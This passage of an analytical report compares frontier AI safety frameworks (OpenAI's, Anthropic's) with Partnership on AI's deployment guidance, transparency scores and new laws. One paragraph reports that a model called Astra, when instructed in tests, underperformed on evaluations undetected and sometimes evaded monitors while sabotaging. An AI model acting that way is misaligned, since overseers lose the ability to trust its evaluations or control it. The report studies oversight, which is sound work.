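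The safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work by mistake, including long tasks unrelated to cyber security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API stops.

It is debatable whether OpenAI halted development as its 2025 framework required. After the two-week pause that followed the Hugging Face incident, the company kept a large training run for future versions of the model on hold until 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. By then it had introduced new safety and security requirements for the run, which is arguably the purpose of the required halt. But OpenAI itself wrote the requirements, judged that it had met them and decided when the evidence about Astra was conclusive.

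| Stage | What OpenAI's framework led to | What PAI's guidance would ask |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: OpenAI can't rule out Critical | Stricter controls, and a pause for work that doesn't meet them | The eight guidelines for Frontier and Closed |
| 1 September: OpenAI declares Astra Critical | Safeguards required during development as well as before release | The same eight guidelines |
| 3 September: release, with advanced cyber functions limited to testers | Refusals, monitoring and tiered access | The 22 guidelines for Frontier and Restricted |

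Under the guidance, only Astra's release changed PAI's list, so the discovery that the model could attack well-defended systems would not have affected it. The threshold had its main effect in August, while the model was still inside the company and the list was shortest.

PAI's release types also fit Astra poorly. OpenAI in effect released one model in two ways, making the most dangerous functions available to far fewer people than the rest. Both releases count as Restricted, although the one for a small group of testers is close to PAI's definition of Closed. A provider in this position could follow guideline 2 by treating the testers as its limited trial, and guideline 11 by checking their identities more strictly than those of ordinary customers. But giving everyone the full model behind a content filter would fit PAI's wording equally well.

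PAI's guidance covers risks that OpenAI's threshold leaves out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points about the launch, on subjects such as cyber misuse, alignment, monitoring and the protection of users under 18. None concerns jobs, energy use or human rights. A provider following the guidance would have assessed all three and set a threshold for disclosing severe risks to the labour market.

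### Objections to thresholds

Critics of capability thresholds can point out that companies often don't know whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic had this problem with biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

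Automated research has been no easier to measure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it concluded that the model was below the relevant threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Later in February 2026, it replaced its two thresholds for automated research with a single one, which it reworded in April and July. A model now crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Only the first condition is about what a model can do. The second is a poor early warning because it can be met only after progress has sped up or when the company expects it to.

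A company that can't show its model is below the threshold can act as if the model has crossed it. Anthropic did this with its biological safeguards, and OpenAI did it with Astra in August. This protects the public when test results are uncertain, but Anthropic found that it doesn't persuade anyone else. A company that says it isn't sure its model is dangerous has a weak case for asking its competitors or a government to act.

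Models may also hide what they can do. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that Astra did this mainly when instructed to, and was otherwise less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. OpenAI's framework deals with underperformance by assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability, but a company would first need some reason to suspect that the model was holding back.

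None of this makes PAI's approach more reliable. A provider that can't tell whether its model is dangerous will also struggle to decide whether the model is "significantly" ahead of the state of the art. PAI also relies on much the same evaluations once the provider has its list.

A more serious objection is that developers assess themselves. OpenAI decides when a deployment warrants outside evaluators, and its management can overrule its safety advisers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The standard for those safeguards can also be vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post from 2025, objects that OpenAI generally does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework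 commits it to little. The Astra release supports this criticism, since OpenAI published a refusal rate without giving a minimum acceptable rate.

A company can reply by pointing to decisions that went against its interests. OpenAI, for example, declared Astra Critical even though this delayed the model and limited who could use its best cyber functions. Precise commitments also make failures easier to see. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The round counted as late only because Anthropic's policy set a deadline, whereas PAI's guidance sets no interval for evaluations.

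That example also shows the limits of the reply. Anthropic reported the failures itself, and in the next version of its policy it extended the interval from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. That may well be true, but a company that can rewrite its own rules can always declare a requirement outdated after missing it.

Competition gives companies another reason to rewrite their safety rules. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions prevent a company from copying the least careful developer, but safeguards across the industry could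 still fall step by step if each company stayed only slightly more protective than a less careful competitor.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy was best known for its pledge to pause training. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

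The pledge always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened this to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund observe that many people still took the pledge to be binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

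On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. It mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of AI development. It also argues that no single company can implement some of the strongest safeguards. It cites, for example, a RAND report that found nobody can yet secure a model's weights against the most capable state attackers.

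The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but stronger protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report*, which describes the dangers of its models, including some models it uses only internally, and explains why it considers the benefits worth the risk. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

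Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model in two situations:

- it has a clear lead over its competitors, in which case it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead;
- all its competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures, in which case it will wait until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it has not said which ones.

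Williams and Freund initially criticized the revision but became more positive. They think Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks without the pledge, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Their argument is persuasive about Anthropic's honesty but less reassuring about thresholds in general, because it implies that a pause, the most demanding consequence in the best-known framework, was never likely.

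In some ways the revision brings Anthropic closer to PAI's approach. Earlier versions listed the controls that a future model would need. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead, much like the safety case that PAI recommends before development. Anthropic's main new duties are to assess, explain and publish, as in much of PAI's guidance. OpenAI's framework is also somewhat flexible, since it offers safeguards as examples rather than as a definitive checklist.

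The resemblance is not evidence that PAI influenced the change, which Anthropic attributes to ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards it could not achieve alone.

The frameworks are also still more specific than the guidance about what should trigger a decision and who should make it. Anthropic still names the abilities that concern it. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each Risk Report, and if they rely heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and an independent trust must also approve it. Outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. The guidance is stricter on this point, since PAI expects external evaluation of every Frontier model on Restricted release.

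## Checking whether a provider has followed the guidance

Nobody has the job of checking whether a provider follows the guidance as a whole, though external evaluators do test providers' models. Partnership on AI names people who support the text on the guidance website, but no companies that have adopted it. It does not require providers to report what they have done, and there is no penalty for falling short. Web searches found no provider that says it applies the guidance, though some may follow it without saying so.

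The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes Partnership on AI's guidance in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Users can submit examples of how they have used a tool, and the entry for the guidance has none. This is weak evidence that providers haven't followed the guidance, because a company has little to gain from submitting an example.

In its timeline, Partnership on AI (PAI) records that Google DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on data workers in 2022, and that 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, reported on their use of its framework for synthetic media. The entry for the model guidance mentions only its release. PAI would probably have named an adopter if it had one that was willing to be named.

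Some companies may still be following parts of the guidance by applying other PAI documents. Under guideline 17, PAI refers providers to its material on data workers, and under guideline 21, to its synthetic media framework.

### PAI's promised reports

In 2023 Partnership on AI (PAI) said it would bring together a group to apply the guidance in practice, through "yearly case examples or analysis via a public reporting process". PAI's *Workstream* page for the project lists six posts, and none is titled as a case example. PAI has also published two progress reports that it describes as building on the guidance, and these could count as the promised "analysis".

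*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, 2025) examines what 12 providers were doing in November 2024 to document the effects of their models after release. It divides this work into 18 processes and rates 17 of them by how many of the providers had adopted each one.

| Level of adoption | Processes at that level |
|---|---|
| High (7 to 12 providers) | Committing money or staff to research on societal effects; explaining how users can give feedback |
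| Medium (4 to 6) | Giving outside researchers access; monitoring for incidents; monitoring for policy violations; summarising user feedback |
| Low (1 to 3, or partial adoption only) | Eight processes, including reports on labour, environmental effects and usage, and summaries of incidents |
| None | Reporting incidents systematically to a third party; tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders; tracking watermarks or other identifiers |

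The medium rating for monitoring may be close to the best that this group of providers could have achieved. Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed seven of the 12 providers for an open model, whose use is hard to monitor, and five for a model with restricted access.

The ratings also do not measure compliance with the guidance. Pratt and Tanjaya say their work explores six practices from the guidance, but five of these are only recommended practices on the Frontier and Restricted list. A provider could score badly on all five and still meet PAI's minimum. The sixth, monitoring and reporting environmental impacts, is a baseline practice, and few providers had adopted it. The ratings do not account for quality either, so a thorough incident monitoring system counts the same as a poor one.

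Across the ratings, Pratt and Tanjaya found significant progress only where companies had a business reason to act, such as collecting feedback they could use to train models. Reporting incidents to a third party makes companies no money, and none of the 12 did it systematically. If commercial interest explains most of what providers do, voluntary guidance will have the least effect on practices that companies would not have adopted without it.

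Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) notes that a report by NIST, the US standards institute, cited this work. The citation is evidence of official interest in measuring the effects of models, but it gives little indication of whether providers use the guidance.

PAI published the second report on 29 April 2026 (Partnership on AI, *Resource Library*). It covers 13 providers and 19 processes (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). It adds Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek and omits BigCode and Inflection, so differences between the two reports may partly reflect which companies each one covers.

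Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) rates leading providers separately from the rest. The leaders had made significant progress in sharing information about usage and moderate progress in the other three areas: user feedback, incidents and policy violations, and research on societal effects. The rest had made only limited progress on incidents. PAI's summary rates their progress in sharing usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another, so that rating needs to be checked against the full report.

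Several of PAI's findings are directly relevant to the guidelines. Providers now publish more than before about possible effects on jobs, including risks to entry-level workers, but have not published research on the abuse of data workers or other risks in how they source labour. They report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but it is not known how common other kinds of misuse are. They also put more effort into collecting feedback on security flaws than on wider safety concerns.

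In July, Partnership on AI (2026) invited organisations to record their actions, progress and results in its Global AI Progress Hub, which will open to the public in spring 2027. PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field of responsible AI has no shortage of principles but lacks proof. Companies will write their own entries, so the hub will provide that proof only if somebody checks them. PAI plans to assess the entries in an annual report, using a method that people from inside and outside its membership will help to design.

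### Independent scores

Two other groups of researchers have scored AI companies on matters that overlap with the guidance. Neither set out to test compliance with it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how the models are used and what effects they have. The first two are on PAI's "key ingredient list", and the rest falls under its guidelines on monitoring and transparency reporting. Companies were more willing to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but less open about their methods.

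The 2025 index added questions about how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them, so a company that disclosed exactly the same information in both years could have lost points. It also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The 18-point fall therefore does not mean that every company became more secretive, but the index still concludes that the progress seen in 2024 has deteriorated.

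According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The index team prepared the reports for the other six, among them Anthropic and Mistral. This difference matters because a company that fills in its own report can point to documents an outsider might miss, or decide to disclose new information in it.

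The other set of scores concerns the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, starting in July 2023. Sixteen companies eventually made the eight commitments, on subjects including red teaming, the security of unreleased weights, ways to identify AI-generated content and public reporting. In 2025, researchers used a detailed rubric to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping its commitments.

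Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, had the six highest scores, each at least 60 per cent. Forum membership may not be the cause, since they are also large companies with the staff to publish long safety documents. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments, so a high score was usually possible.

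The most striking result was for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Apple, IBM, Meta and Nvidia, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50 per cent. Apple probably takes some steps to protect its models but had published nothing that earned a point. The score reflects what the public can verify, so it is a poor measure of how hard it would be to steal a model.

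Outsiders also can't confirm that a company follows PAI's security guideline unless the company lets an auditor in. The guideline's baseline practices include penetration tests and protocols for fixing flaws, but they don't include publishing the test results, and publishing them could help a thief.

### Example: Anthropic's public record in 2026

Anthropic is a useful company to audit because it publishes a lot. It sells access to its models through an API, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a model that "advances the frontier" in coding and problem-solving. The list for Frontier models on Restricted release therefore applies.

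An auditor would have to note which version of a model each result comes from. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards, so a test of one may be weak evidence about the other. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards to stop it from doing certain dangerous work in biology and cyber security.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and has no new worrying alignment properties. An outsider would also need the evidence on Fable 5 to check this reasoning.

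The marks below are provisional. They rest on the opening summaries of those two cards, Anthropic's public statements about its tests and safeguards, and the outside reviews already described, so a full reading of the cards could raise some of them. "Shown" would mean that this evidence confirms the main baseline practices. The second column indicates whether Partnership on AI makes publication part of the baseline.

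| Guideline | Publication in the baseline? | Public evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Yes, unless harmful | Work with the evaluation company Irregular; a pledge to give independent evaluators access | Partly shown |
| Red teaming | Yes, "responsibly" | An account of tests in which models attacked computer systems | Partly shown |
| Key ingredients | Yes, unless harmful | System cards with evaluation results | Partly shown |
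| Monitoring | No | Monitoring and filters on released models; studies of how people use Claude | Partly shown |
| Incident reporting | No | A public account of six test runs that broke into real systems | Partly shown |
| Labour sourcing | Not explicitly | No figures on data workers' pay | Not publicly shown |
| Environmental impact | Yes | No figures on energy or emissions | Not publicly shown |
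| Labour market risk | Yes | The Anthropic Economic Index, which studies the use of Claude at work | Partly shown |

"Partly shown" covers very different situations. Anthropic's report on the break-ins during its tests is detailed, but the general procedure is missing, including who can report an incident and when Anthropic tells a regulator. For external evaluation, by contrast, the September pledge describes a procedure, but a reader would need dates, model versions and the evaluators' own findings to see that it had worked for a particular release.

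On jobs, Pratt and Tanjaya praised Anthropic's usage reports as an early example for others to build on. But under the guideline, providers should do more than report usage data, starting with defining a threshold for severe risk. Readers of a study showing that many programmers use Claude still wouldn't know how many job losses Anthropic would consider severe.

The two guidelines marked "not publicly shown" should be interpreted differently. If Anthropic paid every data worker twice the local living wage, it would meet PAI's baseline practice on pay even if it published nothing about it. For environmental impact, PAI wants providers to report as well as measure. If a full search of Anthropic's documents still found no figures, the company would have missed the reporting half of the baseline, even if it measures its electricity use.

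Companies may also have good reasons for not publishing information. A contract may prevent them from naming a supplier, and a detailed account of their monitoring could help people evade it. They may have given the information to a regulator instead. An outsider who finds no record of a practice should therefore ask the company for one before concluding that the practice does not exist. A refusal would be more informative than the lack of a published record, especially where publication is part of the baseline.

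A published monitoring policy doesn't show that a company acts on its alerts. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, dismissed an alert before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Binding and formal counterparts

Some of what PAI asks for is now required by law in places, which gives outsiders a better way to check whether providers do it. The EU's AI Act imposes documentation duties on providers of general-purpose models, and further duties on those whose models pose systemic risk. The European Commission can fine providers that breach these duties. Companies can also sign the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

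The table compares these rules and California's SB 53 with the guidelines they most resemble.

| Guideline | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect models with systemic risk | Explain in a public framework how the company secures unreleased weights |
| Risk management | Code signatories adopt a safety framework | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
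| Internal evaluation and red teaming | Evaluate models with systemic risk, including by adversarial testing | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| External evaluation | Code signatories arrange it for models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Key ingredients | Keep technical documentation for regulators; publish a summary of training content | Publish a report with each new frontier model |
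| Downstream documentation | Inform companies that build on the model | No direct counterpart |
| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents to regulators | Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days |
| Environmental impact | Record energy use in the technical documentation | None |
| Synthetic content | Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | None |
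| Labour sourcing and labour market risk | None | None |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, like the guidance. OpenAI says its agreements with outside evaluators fulfil the Accord. If that is right, the Accord overlaps with guideline 7.

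California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and prohibits it from making materially false statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. PAI, by contrast, cannot penalize a company that falsely claims to follow its guidance, though a general consumer protection law might apply.

These rules are also narrower than the guidelines. A developer could report every incident that California's law covers without mentioning that its model gives worse answers to some groups of users, a problem developers should look for under PAI's monitoring guideline. No rule in the table covers data workers' wages or severe effects on employment. These are among the subjects where voluntary guidance could add most, but the Anthropic example suggests they are hard to check from public documents.

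Much of the information the laws do require goes to governments, not the public. EU regulators can ask for a model's technical documentation, including its energy use, but a researcher outside government has no right to see it. Partnership on AI complains in its 2026 report that both voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly rely on private disclosure, which it argues can't create the trust and accountability that public information makes possible. A regulator may be better able than any outsider to judge whether a company is telling the truth, but its findings can't help customers or workers who never learn of them.

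### PAI's advice to the EU

When Partnership on AI (PAI) published its checklists in November 2024, it also advised the European officials responsible for the Code of Practice to revise the rules as models change, tailor them to types of model and release, and include organisations other than providers. It presented its own guidance as an example of all three. PAI was advocating for policymakers to build on its work, so this is not independent evidence that the guidance had succeeded.

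There is little evidence that the advice changed the Code. Partnership on AI (PAI) says in its timeline that it contributed to drafting the Code in 2025, but it does not identify any passage that changed as a result. The drafting process was open to companies, civil society groups and academics, so taking part did not guarantee influence. Independent experts had already written a first draft when PAI published its advice.

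Similarities between the texts don't settle the question either. The Code and the guidance both cover external evaluation and incident reports, but these were common proposals by 2024, and the AI Act already required providers to report serious incidents. The Act also had separate duties for models with systemic risk, which is one form of the tailoring that PAI recommended. The Code seems to depart from PAI's third recommendation, since its commitments are for model providers. Hosts and most adapters have no role in it comparable to the one PAI gave them in July 2024.

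PAI may have influenced details more than the overall design, and open models are one place to look for that influence. Pratt and Tanjaya note that the second draft of the Code treated it as an "open question" how providers could monitor such models without harming the people who build on them. PAI had been working on that problem since its workshop with GitHub. Showing that PAI affected the answer would require comparing its submissions with the successive drafts and finding a change that followed PAI's wording or an argument that only PAI had made.
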